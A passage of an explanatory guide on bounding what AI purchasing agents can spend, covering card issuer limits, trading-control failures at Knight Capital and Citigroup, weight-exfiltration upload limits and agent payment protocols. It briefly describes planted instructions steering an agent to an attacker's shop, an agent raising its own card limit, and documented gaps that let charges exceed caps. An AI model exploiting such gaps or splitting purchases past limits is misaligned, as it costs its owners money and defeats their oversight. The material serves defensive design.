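Stripe also limits how many requests can be in progress at once, normally to 50. Such a limit doesn't bound the total number of requests, because a new one can start whenever an old one finishes. But it can reduce how far an agent overshoots a budget that counts costs only after each call. In the earlier example, eight simultaneous calls could take the model account $4.80 past its cap. A limit of two simultaneous calls would reduce that to at most $1.20.

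A company that wants a limit based on how much it could lose generally has to add its own, for example on the proxy between the agent and the service. Stripe suggests that customers run a bucket limit on their own side to avoid sending requests too quickly. The same code could limit an agent to five payouts a day if it runs where the agent can't change or bypass it.

### When refusals lead to retries

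Software usually retries a refused request. Stripe advises customers to wait longer after each failed attempt and to vary the waits randomly, so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. If the wait starts at 1 second and doubles each time, ten retries take about 17 minutes.

Retrying costs more when the model handles it, because the model rereads its whole context before each attempt. Rereading the 70,000-token context from the earlier example costs $0.35. An agent that retries a refused email once a minute for an hour therefore spends at least $21, more than half its daily budget, and may never send the message.

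Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them independently. If the email tool, the agent framework and the model each try three times, a single message can generate 27 requests. Letting ordinary code handle the waiting, and reporting the failure to the model only after a fixed number of attempts, is cheaper.

### Limiting outgoing data

A bucket limit can count bytes instead of actions, so that larger transfers use more of the allowance. At 10 GB a day, copying 2 TB takes 200 days, ignoring any initial burst. Copying a 5 MB customer list at that rate takes less than a minute, and copying a password is almost instant, so the limit protects only very large secrets.

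The weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, are one such secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts them at hundreds of gigabytes or more. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt argued that this size makes weights easier to protect than emails or source code. In the most favourable case, a laboratory could limit the total data leaving its servers so tightly that an attacker who fully controlled them still couldn't take the weights, while customers continued to use the model normally. He also said such limits are relatively simple to enforce.

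In May 2025, Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing network traffic, among the measures it was using to protect model weights. In the announcement, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even if an attacker had otherwise broken deep into its systems. This was a forecast, so it does not show that the limits were already that strict.

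The main difficulty is leaving room for legitimate traffic. Suppose a popular service sends its users 200 GB of text a day. A thief who could hide data in that traffic might take 2 TB in ten days, or sooner if the data could be compressed. Separate limits for each data centre would help against a thief who had broken into only one. The laboratory also has to use the time it gains to look for thefts, because even a theft that would take 200 days succeeds if nobody looks for it.

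### Knight Capital, 2012

Automated trading is a precedent for AI agents. Trading software sends orders faster than people can approve them, and regulators have published detailed accounts of what happened when limits failed.

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, traded out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

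Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. On 1 August, a setting intended for the new code activated the old function on that server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

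Knight had limits, but they didn't stop orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned of others. If these positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

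Detection was also poor. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing soon after trading began, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so the router kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

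A simple limit on orders per second might not have prevented many of Knight's excess orders. Its router normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so the limit would have needed to be very high. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check could have stopped the excess at any speed, because a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares should never lead to purchases of more than 1,000.

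### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the one for dollar value, creating a $444 billion basket of orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces the basket through the bank's systems.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stock orders | Value |
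|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained available for sale | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The bank sold shares before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped about $418 billion of the orders, but the bank still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes during the sale.

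The most important gap was that the London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket. It had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock order, but 349 orders of that size could add up to $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard limit on whole baskets in 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have stopped all the orders.

London had a soft limit of $100 million on the basket. A data feed was unavailable, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. It appeared in a pop-up window with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together. A final window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

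The amount sold was relatively small partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the day. It was designed to follow the market's normal trading volume, but here it also acted as a rate limit. Selling began at about 08:56:40. The trader noticed something wrong at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. The bank sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so a stop button that worked on the first attempt might have prevented several hundred million dollars of sales.

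The bank's monitoring teams did not help stop the orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, reports that one team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed its colleagues 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Another team, covering for absent staff, did not respond to 284 alerts about unusually large orders.

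The bank had also weakened a control that suspended trading in a stock when the price moved too far. In March 2020, it raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed that change until after the incident. Within two weeks of the incident, the bank had restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit on each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard limit on whole baskets in London.

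### What the trading rules require

The US rule that Knight broke, which was already in force in 2012, requires brokers to prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. SEC staff explain that brokers must also reject orders that are too large or badly priced, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC requires brokers to have direct and exclusive control over these checks, much as an agent's limits need to be set where the agent can't change them.

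*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK has kept in its own law, requires trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it, which avoids the delay that lets spending exceed a cap. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

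The regulation also deals with resets by requiring firms to count how often an automated strategy runs and disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The purchasing agent's company could do the same with email. If the email tool switched off after every 50 messages and only a named employee could restart it, an unattended agent could send at most 50 messages over a weekend, compared with about 36,000 under the rate limit alone. However, orders might have to wait until Monday.

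Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event. Citigroup's 284 alerts about large orders all appeared within about six seconds of one another, yet selling continued for nearly 14 minutes. A fast alert therefore helps only if somebody acts on it or software stops the activity automatically.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), reproduced in the FCA's handbook, separately requires exchanges to limit the number of orders per second from each member, to prevent disorderly trading and to keep exchanges within their capacity. As with Stripe's limits, the customer still needs its own limit based on what it can afford to lose.

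The quality of firms' controls still varies under these rules. An August 2025 FCA review of trading firms' controls, summarised by the law firm CMS in *FCA*, found that most of the firms understood their obligations but that their compliance varied significantly, even after allowing for differences in size and complexity.

The European regulation also allows a firm to override a block on an order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The firm's risk managers must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. An agent's owner could apply the same rule to requests above a limit, provided the person approving them can see the total amount without searching through hundreds of warnings.

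## Issuing the agent a card with amount and merchant limits

The purchasing agent pays with a virtual card limited to $200 a purchase and $1,000 a month. The bank or payment company that issues the card checks both limits when a seller asks it to approve a purchase. Much of the overspending on a card happens because the issuer does not check the limits again when the seller collects the money, which can be weeks later.

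### One purchase from request to capture

Stripe's Issuing service lets a company create cards and set limits on them. Suppose the purchasing agent uses one of these cards to order $180 of printer paper from an online shop. The request for $180 travels through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to Stripe. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks that the company's balance covers the purchase, that the card is active and that the company's spending controls allow it. If any of these checks fails, Stripe declines the purchase without consulting the company. Otherwise, it can ask the company's own server for a decision before it answers the shop.

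The issuer's approval is called the authorization. The shop has not been paid yet, but Stripe deducts $180 from the company's balance and holds it in reserve.

The shop collects the money in a second step, the capture. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* says that capture normally follows authorization within 24 hours, but that hotels, airlines and car-rental companies can capture up to 31 days later. A capture of an approved purchase always succeeds, regardless of the spending controls, the company's server or the card's status.

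Freezing the card stops new purchases but not approved ones. If the agent has booked three hotel rooms at $190 each when its owner freezes the card, the hotels can still collect the $570. Stripe's *Issuing disputes* explains that a customer can't dispute an authorization and that the seller decides whether to reverse it, so the owner would have to ask each hotel to cancel. U.S. Bank's card lock also lets pending and recurring charges go through. Letting a card expire may not end subscriptions either, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards until the customer cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder.

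### Setting the amounts

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes limits on each authorization and on total spending over periods such as a day, week or month. The periods start at midnight UTC, so an agent can spend a full monthly cap just before a reset and another just after it, as with other fixed windows.

If a company sets no spending limits, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day. A company that sets only a $200 limit per purchase appears to lose that default, which would leave no cap on the day's total. A limit on one category of seller doesn't restrict the others, so if the company's only limit is $200 on stationery purchases, the agent can still spend more than that at an electronics shop. Stripe also caps any single authorization at $10,000 unless its support staff remove the cap.

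Lithic, another card provider, uses rolling periods. According to its *Spend Limits*, a daily limit covers the previous 24 hours and a monthly limit covers roughly the previous 25 days. This prevents the doubling at the end of the month, but an agent with a $1,000 monthly limit could still spend $1,000 on 1 October and another $1,000 on 27 October. Lithic treats a card limit of 0 as no limit, so an owner who enters 0 to stop an agent would instead remove the card's limit.

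Issuers also differ in how refunds affect the spending total. If an agent spends $900 on a Lithic card with a $1,000 monthly limit and gets a full refund four days later, it can't make another $900 purchase that week. Marqeta's *Controlling spending* says its system restores the refunded amount, although the purchase still counts towards any limit on the number of purchases. Lithic's method is safer for an agent stuck in a loop of buying and returning goods, because each round could add delivery charges.

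*Velocity controls*, from the US bank Cross River, describes a lifetime total that resets only if somebody deletes the control and creates it again. This makes it a better cap for an agent that may run unattended for months, but an agent that could change the settings could reset the total itself. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls* warns that detaching a control from a card and reattaching it also resets its count.

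Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a connection that lets an agent create cards, and suggests that agents could adjust a card's limit as spending approaches it. A purchasing agent with those permissions could raise its own limit or issue itself another card. The company using the agent should give these permissions only to separate software that does not read suppliers' messages or web pages.

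### When the total arrives late

Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis" and warns of delays of up to 30 seconds. Suppose an agent's card has a $1,000 monthly cap, and the agent has spent nothing this month when it makes ten $200 purchases within 30 seconds. If Stripe has added none of them to the total when it checks the tenth, it approves all ten, and the agent spends $2,000.

The result is worse if the agent has already spent $800. Each of the ten purchases then appears to bring the total to exactly $1,000, so all of them pass and the real total reaches $2,800. In general, let *B* be the cap, *p* the per-purchase limit and *n* the most purchases the agent can make in any period as long as the delay. Then

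approved spending ≤ *B* + (*n* − 1)*p*

The issuer approves a purchase only if the recorded total plus that purchase is at most *B*. The record can be missing only the other *n* − 1 purchases made during the delay, each at most *p*.

An agent that clicks through web shops would struggle to complete ten checkouts in 30 seconds, but one that orders through software interfaces might manage it. The company can prevent the overshoot by making the agent's payment tool wait a minute between purchases. That reduces *n* to 1 if the delay stays below 30 seconds, but "best-effort" means this isn't guaranteed.

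Other issuers have similar delays. Highnote says the results of its controls may take up to 15 seconds to appear. It also offers cooldown periods of a minute or an hour between purchases, but if the cooldown relies on the same delayed count, two purchases arriving together could both pass. Lithic calls its totals "eventually consistent", meaning they become correct after some delay, and says spending may exceed the limit in rare cases.

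### Asking the company's server

A company can avoid the delay by keeping its own total. After a purchase passes Stripe's checks, Stripe can send the details to the company's server, which approves or declines the purchase. The details include the amount, the seller's name and category, and any notes the company attached to the card, such as an order number.

The server can apply the reservation method already described for model calls. If ten $200 purchases arrive together, it approves five and declines the rest.

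The server can also apply narrower checks than the card's general limits. If a staff member has approved an order of $99 from one supplier, the server can decline a request for $140 or one from a different seller. The agent must not be able to edit the order record, or a planted instruction could lead it to change the order and then make the matching purchase.

If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting the company chose earlier, as Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains. The safe setting is to decline, because a burst of purchases could itself slow the server down. If the company has not connected a server, Stripe approves every purchase that passes its own checks.

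Another exception applies when Stripe can't answer the card network. Customers with their own range of card numbers can set rules for the network to approve purchases in Stripe's place. Stripe tells these customers to treat a purchase as approved if the network approved it, even if Stripe declined it. Stripe holds no money for such a purchase, but the seller may still collect the money.

### When the seller collects more

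The server sees the amount the seller requests, which can be lower than the amount the seller eventually captures. A restaurant, for example, may request approval for the bill and add the tip later. Stripe warns that tips and fees posted afterwards can take spending past a limit.

Card networks let some sellers charge more than the approved amount, and Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* lists the limits. Taxis, restaurants, bars and beauty salons can add 20%, while hotels and cruise lines can add 15%. Car-rental companies can add 15% or $75, whichever is greater, so a $40 rental could cost $115. The limit is also 15% for other purchases made without presenting the card, which include most online orders, so $1,000 of approved orders could cost $1,150.

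Airwallex has to honour captures within these margins, but a seller can technically capture more than they allow. In an example from Stripe, a seller receives approval for $75 and captures $92, 23% more. The charge goes through, and the customer's remedy is to dispute the extra $17 afterwards.

Sellers sometimes request more money after the first approval. A hotel approved for $100 may request another $20 for room service, and the company's server can decline the addition. Fuel purchases are harder to limit because the pump requests approval before anyone knows how much fuel the customer will take. Stripe receives a request for $1 and holds $100 by default. The amount of a foreign-currency purchase can also change slightly after approval, since the final amount in the card's currency is not fixed until capture.

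A company that wants to keep ordinary online spending below $1,000 can set the cap at $869, because $869 × 1.15 is just under $1,000. Lithic offers rules that hold extra money for expected tips and fuel. With such margins, the issuer may decline purchases that would have fit within the limit. True Link Financial's *Spending Limits* gives the example of a $28 restaurant bill on a card with a $30 limit. The restaurant may request approval for more than $30 to allow for a tip, and the issuer would decline the request.

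### Captures without any approval

A seller can also collect money without an authorization, which payment companies call a force capture or force post. In *Spending card (negative balance)*, Procurify, a purchasing-software company whose cards run on Stripe, gives the example of a payment on an aeroplane, where the terminal is offline and sends the charge after landing. Sellers sometimes also capture a payment that the issuer declined. Procurify says customers can't block force captures because some are legitimate, although others are fraudulent.

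| Issuer | Period of the limit | Documented ways past it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Calendar periods, from midnight UTC | Totals up to 30 seconds late; later tips and fees; force captures |
| Lithic | Rolling: 24 hours, about 25 days, one year; also lifetime | Late totals; force captures |
| Highnote | Mostly calendar periods in UTC | Results up to 15 seconds late |
| Marqeta | One purchase, day, week, month or lifetime | Final amount above the first authorization |
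| Cross River | Mostly rolling; also lifetime | Limits do not apply to captures |
| Airwallex | One purchase | Captures above the approved amount |

If *g* is the fraction that sellers add to approved amounts and *F* is the total of any force captures, the two kinds of overshoot combine into

money collected ≤ (1 + *g*)(*B* + (*n* − 1)*p*) + *F*

If ten purchases fall inside the delay and 15% is added to each, charges can reach $3,220 plus *F* despite the purchasing agent's $1,000 cap. If the company's server keeps an exact total, the maximum falls to $1,150 plus *F*. The card's settings don't limit *F*, but only a seller can submit a force capture, so *F* depends mainly on which sellers get the card number.

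### What a prepaid balance adds

Stripe's customers normally pay for card purchases from a balance they fund in advance. If the company puts in $1,000 at the start of the month, the sixth $200 purchase should fail for lack of funds, even if the monthly spending total is out of date, because Stripe deducts each purchase from the balance when it approves it. The balance belongs to the company's account rather than to one card, so other cards may draw on it too.

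A monthly limit also refills on the first of the month, while a balance does not refill until somebody adds money. A top-up from a US bank account can take up to five business days to arrive, according to Stripe's *Issuing balance*. Automatic top-ups would remove this protection, as they did for the model accounts.

The balance can still go negative. Procurify explains that force captures can cause this, and Airwallex says that captures above the approved amount can do so in its own wallets. An expired hold can have the same effect. If a hotel waits too long to capture $200, Stripe returns the money to the balance, but the hotel can still collect it. If the agent has spent the whole balance in the meantime, the company is $200 short. Spending limits can have a similar gap. In *Spend Limit Improvements*, Chuan Zhang (2024) announced that Lithic would stop counting an approved but uncollected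 purchase toward the limit once its validity period ended, which can take up to 30 days.

Some accounts are designed to go negative. Stripe's *Post-fund your integration with Dynamic Reserves* describes an arrangement in which businesses spend first and pay afterwards. The balance doesn't cap spending on those accounts, so the credit limit matters.

### What a single-use card adds

A single-use card stops working after one payment. A thief who later steals the number from the shop can't make new purchases with it, and the shop can't charge it again for an unwanted subscription. The company can create such a card for each order and set its limit to the order's price. Stripe's customers can also give an agent a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions.

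Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* defines what counts as one payment. Stripe cancels the card after approving a purchase of more than $1. Approvals of $1 or less don't count unless the seller collects the money, because sellers often use them to test whether a card works. Declined purchases don't count either, so an agent can keep trying until one succeeds.

Cancelling a card does not stop a force capture. In one of Stripe's examples, Stripe cancels a single-use card after a $15 purchase, but a $5 force capture still goes through. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* advises customers who could not afford a second charge to add a spending limit and a date on which the card locks. It recommends a lifetime limit because a daily or monthly one would refill if somebody unlocked the card.

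A single-use card limits the number of payments but not their size, so it also needs an amount limit. If the agent can freely request new cards, these limits don't cap its total spending, since ten cards with $200 each allow $2,000. Stripe lets the company set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards.

### Restricting where the agent can buy

Card networks assign each seller a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its type of business. An issuer can block listed categories or allow only listed ones. The second method suits an agent better because the company does not have to foresee every unsuitable kind of seller. Stripe gives the example of a travel agent program whose card works only at airlines and hotels.

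The code describes the seller, not the goods. A shop in the office-supplies category may also sell phones and games consoles. A large marketplace or supermarket sells goods from many categories, so allowing its code permits the purchase of nearly everything it stocks.

Gift cards widen the category further. If an allowed stationer sells them, the agent could buy five $200 gift cards in a month and email the codes to an outsider. Each purchase would pass the category and amount checks, but the company's limits would not apply to what the outsider bought with the codes.

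Stripe can also allow or block purchases based on the seller's country. This could stop an order from an unfamiliar foreign website, but not one from a foreign supplier that sells through a domestic marketplace, if the marketplace is the seller that requests the payment.

Limiting a card to one seller is narrower, but it depends on recognising that seller. Stripe offers controls by merchant ID only in a private preview that customers must apply to join. Marqeta compares merchant IDs exactly and warns that the same seller may send 1234567890 in one purchase and 000001234567890 in another, depending on its bank. If a customer's list omits one version, the issuer will decline purchases from an allowed seller or let through purchases from a blocked one when that version is sent. Solaris, a European issuer, has no list of merchant IDs, so its *Card spending controls* tells customers to get them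 from the seller or the seller's bank.

Privacy, a US virtual-card company, identifies a seller by the description the seller sends with the charge. Its help page *Merchant-Locked Cards* says a seller may use slightly different descriptions for different products.

Fluz's *Merchant-locked virtual cards* describes a different lock, in which the card locks to the first seller that gets a charge approved, and the customer can't choose that seller beforehand. This protects against later theft of the card number, but not against a planted instruction that sends the agent to an attacker's shop for its first purchase, because the card would then lock to the attacker.

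Even an accurate merchant lock controls only who receives the money. The agent can still order the wrong goods from an approved supplier or have an order delivered to the wrong address.

### Splitting a purchase

If the agent needs 30 ink cartridges at $20 each, the issuer declines a single order for $600 but approves three orders of $200 each. After the decline, the agent may try smaller orders because its task is to restock the cartridges, without intending to evade the limit.

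People have split purchases on US government purchase cards for years. Federal employees can make small purchases without competitive bids if the price is reasonable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, the threshold for these purchases was originally $2,500 and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017. An employee who wants to avoid the extra work of a larger purchase therefore has a reason to divide it into smaller ones.

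FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general had identified about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million. The number of actual splits may be much lower. An older audit of the same department, also reported by FEDweek, gives clearer examples. One employee bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then another 16 from the same seller 22 minutes later. Another split an order for three copier rentals into three payments over four minutes. The auditors blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately.

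The *Purchase Card Initiative Report* (2018) from CIGIE, a council of US inspectors general, describes a review by auditors at 20 agencies. They selected 1,255 high-risk purchases and found that 501 broke the rules in one of five ways, including splitting a purchase to stay under a limit and buying from sellers in prohibited categories. They found no evidence of fraud. Because the auditors chose purchases that looked risky, the 40% failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary purchases, but it does show that written rules about categories and amounts did not reliably prevent violations.

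The $1,000 monthly cap still holds, but splitting a large purchase into smaller ones avoids the review that the $200 limit is meant to trigger. Limiting the number of purchases, which Cross River allows, helps. With at most two purchases a day, the agent could spend up to $400 a day, not counting anything the seller adds. The company's server could also add up all purchases from one supplier over 24 hours and compare the total with $200. This check would catch the bed cables, but not an order divided among several suppliers.

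### Recovering an overcharge

If a seller captures $92 after getting approval for $75, the company can dispute the $17 difference. Stripe's *Transactions that were incorrectly or defectively executed, belatedly executed or not executed* suggests asking the seller for a refund first. If that fails, the company submits its evidence and Stripe passes the dispute to the card network. The company can submit a dispute only once and can't add evidence later.

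Stripe says the process typically takes 30 to 90 days. The filing deadline depends on the network and the reason for the dispute. Visa allows 110 days for most disputes about fraud or processing errors, but 65 days for those about authorization. Mastercard allows 80 days for disputes about authorization, incorrect amounts or duplicate charges.

Disputing a charge is a poor remedy for an agent's own mistakes. Visa and Mastercard define fraud as a purchase in which the cardholder denies taking part, and a company that gave the card to its agent may not be able to deny taking part. If the agent orders the wrong paper, and the shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered at the agreed price, the company has no obvious ground for a dispute and would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

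US law generally limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, including on business cards. The limit applies when someone uses the card without permission and the cardholder gets no benefit. That covers a thief who steals the card number, but it is less clear that it covers an agent that has permission to use the card and follows a planted instruction.

If a runaway agent makes many small purchases, the company may also be unable to recover the money through disputes. The card networks set a minimum amount for disputes, and Stripe may reject a fraud dispute if the same card has had more than 35 within 120 days.

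A bound on the loss has to hold even if every dispute fails, so the company should not subtract expected recoveries from it. Stripe's *How to submit Issuing disputes* says that the company receives the money in its balance only if it wins, and that Stripe can take back a provisional credit. If the agent's approved purchases come to $1,000 but the sellers collect $1,150, the company needs $1,150 available, even if it expects to recover $150 three months later.

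## Using the card networks' and payment protocols' controls for agents

The purchasing agent's virtual card limits how much the agent can spend and, roughly, what kind of seller it can pay, but the issuer has no record of what the company asked the agent to buy. Card networks and technology companies are now building payment systems that send this instruction with the payment, so someone can compare the two before money moves.

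### Tying a payment token to an agent and an instruction

A card network can restrict a payment token to one agent's purchases. Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's system for agent purchases, does this in several steps.

According to Visa's developer guide, the user first enters a card in the agent's app, and the company that runs the agent asks Visa for a payment token. That company must be on Visa's registry, which lets Visa check the agent's digital signatures. The bank that issued the card may ask the user to verify their identity, for example with a one-time passcode. The user then creates a passkey, a secret key that stays on the user's device and unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. If this step fails, the agent can't create a purchase instruction for that user unless Visa has approved an exception.

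For each purchase, the user approves an instruction with the passkey, and the agent requests payment credentials for a specific amount and seller. Visa compares this request with the instruction, then compares the seller's authorization request with the agent's request. Credentials for a $180 order from a stationer should therefore fail for a $900 order at an electronics shop. The agent can enter the credentials in an ordinary checkout form, so the seller doesn't need new software.

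The comparison depends on recognising the seller. Visa says somebody must link the agent's identifier for a seller to the one the seller's bank sends. Merchant-locked cards have the same problem. The registered identity belongs to a company's branded agent, so it doesn't distinguish between running copies of that agent. In one of Visa's two arrangements, an intermediary holds the registration for several agent companies, and its records show which company made a request.

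Visa gives live access only to companies it has approved at each stage of testing. Its product page describes the system as still being developed and deployed, and possibly unavailable in some markets. A company of twenty people would probably have to choose an agent whose provider Visa has already approved.

### Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

Agent Pay is Mastercard's equivalent system. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft specification for proving what a user authorized an agent to buy. For an agent that acts alone, it has three layers of signed records:

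1. The credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card credentials, signs a record that identifies the user and a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs the instruction, which includes the agent's key. It lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the details of the final purchase. They last about five minutes.

Each of the first two layers specifies the key that must sign the next layer, so a verifier can trace the purchase back to the user. An agent whose key isn't in the second layer can't produce a valid third layer.

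The agent sends the payment details to the network and the basket to the seller. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the order. If anyone alters the order, the hash changes, so nobody can attach the payment approval to a different basket. The network can check the price without seeing what the user bought.

Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only, so a description such as "black, with armrests" would guide the agent's search without limiting what it could buy.

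Fourez announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (March 2026) that Mastercard would integrate Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". The published specification was still a version 0.1 draft.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as an open standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

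Each kind of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase, and if the user is present, they sign it directly. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an open mandate, which contains limits and the agent's public key. The agent then chooses a purchase and signs a closed mandate for it.

The seller checks the basket against the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against the open payment mandate before it releases a payment token. Ordinary code must do both checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. A language model also can't run the screen where the user approves a mandate.

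AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It defines limits on the size of a payment, the payees, the cards or accounts, the dates, the number of repeat payments and the total budget. A verifier that finds a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the check as failed.

The payment limit is in cents, so $200 is written as 20000. The budget field has no stated unit, but its example, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. A developer who assumes both are in cents and writes 100000 for a $1,000 budget could authorize $100,000.

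AP2 reached version 0.2 in April 2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied that version's security in *Beyond the Mandate* and found no complete public deployment to test. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol.

### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

Stripe introduced Shared Payment Tokens in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. When a buyer approves a purchase, the company that runs the agent obtains a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller uses the token to charge the buyer's saved payment method through Stripe, without seeing the card number. Stripe refuses charges outside the token's limits.

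The maximum applies to each payment token separately, so the company that runs the agent has to keep its own total across tokens, as with single-use cards. The agent shouldn't be able to issue new tokens without the buyer's approval. The limits also don't specify which goods the agent can buy, so Stripe would accept a $180 charge for the wrong chair.

### x402 and wallet limits

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced the x402 payment protocol in 2025. The protocol lets software pay for online services with stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. When an agent requests a supplier's credit report, for example, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet software signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server sends the report after checking the payment.

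In x402's basic form, the signature covers the exact amount, the recipient, an expiry time and a number that prevents reuse. The seller can't collect more than the signed amount afterwards, whereas some sellers that accept cards can collect more than the authorized amount when they capture the payment.

x402 itself doesn't limit how much an agent spends, so the wallet has to. An early version of Coinbase's client software refused payments above $0.10 unless the programmer raised the limit. Like any per-action limit, this leaves the total open: an agent that pays $0.10 every second spends $8,640 a day. The limit is also only as secure as the machine on which the agent runs.

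A wallet service that holds the signing key can enforce a daily limit that the agent can't change. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can do the same. It checks the allowance, pays and updates the total in a single step, so simultaneous payments can't exceed the limit. If the agent holds the key itself and there is no such contract, the wallet's balance is the only firm limit. The owner can keep the balance small by adding a few dollars at a time.

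### The five systems compared

| System | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | Before money moves? | Who keeps the running total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | User, by approving an instruction | Visa | Yes | Developer guide names nobody | Live for approved companies; still being rolled out |
| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | User, by signing an instruction | Network for payment, seller for goods | Yes, by design | Specification's overview names nobody | Draft; integration announced in March 2026 |
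| AP2 | User, on an approval screen | Credential provider, sometimes network; seller for goods | Yes | Whoever checks the budget; no common record | Version 0.2; no complete public deployment found |
| Stripe Shared Payment Tokens | Agent's company, with the buyer's approval | Stripe | Yes | Stripe for each payment token; agent's company across several | In commercial use since 2025 |
| x402 wallets | Wallet's owner | Wallet software, wallet service or smart contract | Yes | The wallet service or contract, if it has a total limit | Live |

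For card payments, the check comes before authorization, and the overruns at capture that affect ordinary cards can still follow.

### Why a budget needs a shared record

A verifier can check a per-purchase limit using only the signed mandate and the proposed purchase, by confirming that the price does not exceed the limit. Any number of verifiers can do this separately and reach the same answer.

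To enforce a budget *B*, the verifier also needs *s*, the total already spent, because it has to check that *s* + *a* ≤ *B*, where *a* is the amount of the new purchase. Under a $1,000 budget, the same $200 purchase with the same mandate should pass when *s* is $600 and fail when *s* is $900. The mandate can't contain *s*, because the user signed it before the agent bought anything.

The agent could attach receipts for its earlier purchases, but the verifier couldn't tell whether any were missing, so someone other than the agent has to record every approval. AP2 requires the verifier to keep a running total of approved payments, but it doesn't set up a record that several verifiers share. If a mandate allows two cards from two credential providers, and each provider keeps its own total, the agent could spend $1,000 through each. With *k* separate totals, the bound becomes *k* × *B*.

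Some software may not keep a running total of purchases. Farigate, a vendor of software that checks AP2 mandates, says its product records budget and repeat-payment limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across purchases. An owner could test for this by setting a $10 budget and attempting two $6 purchases.

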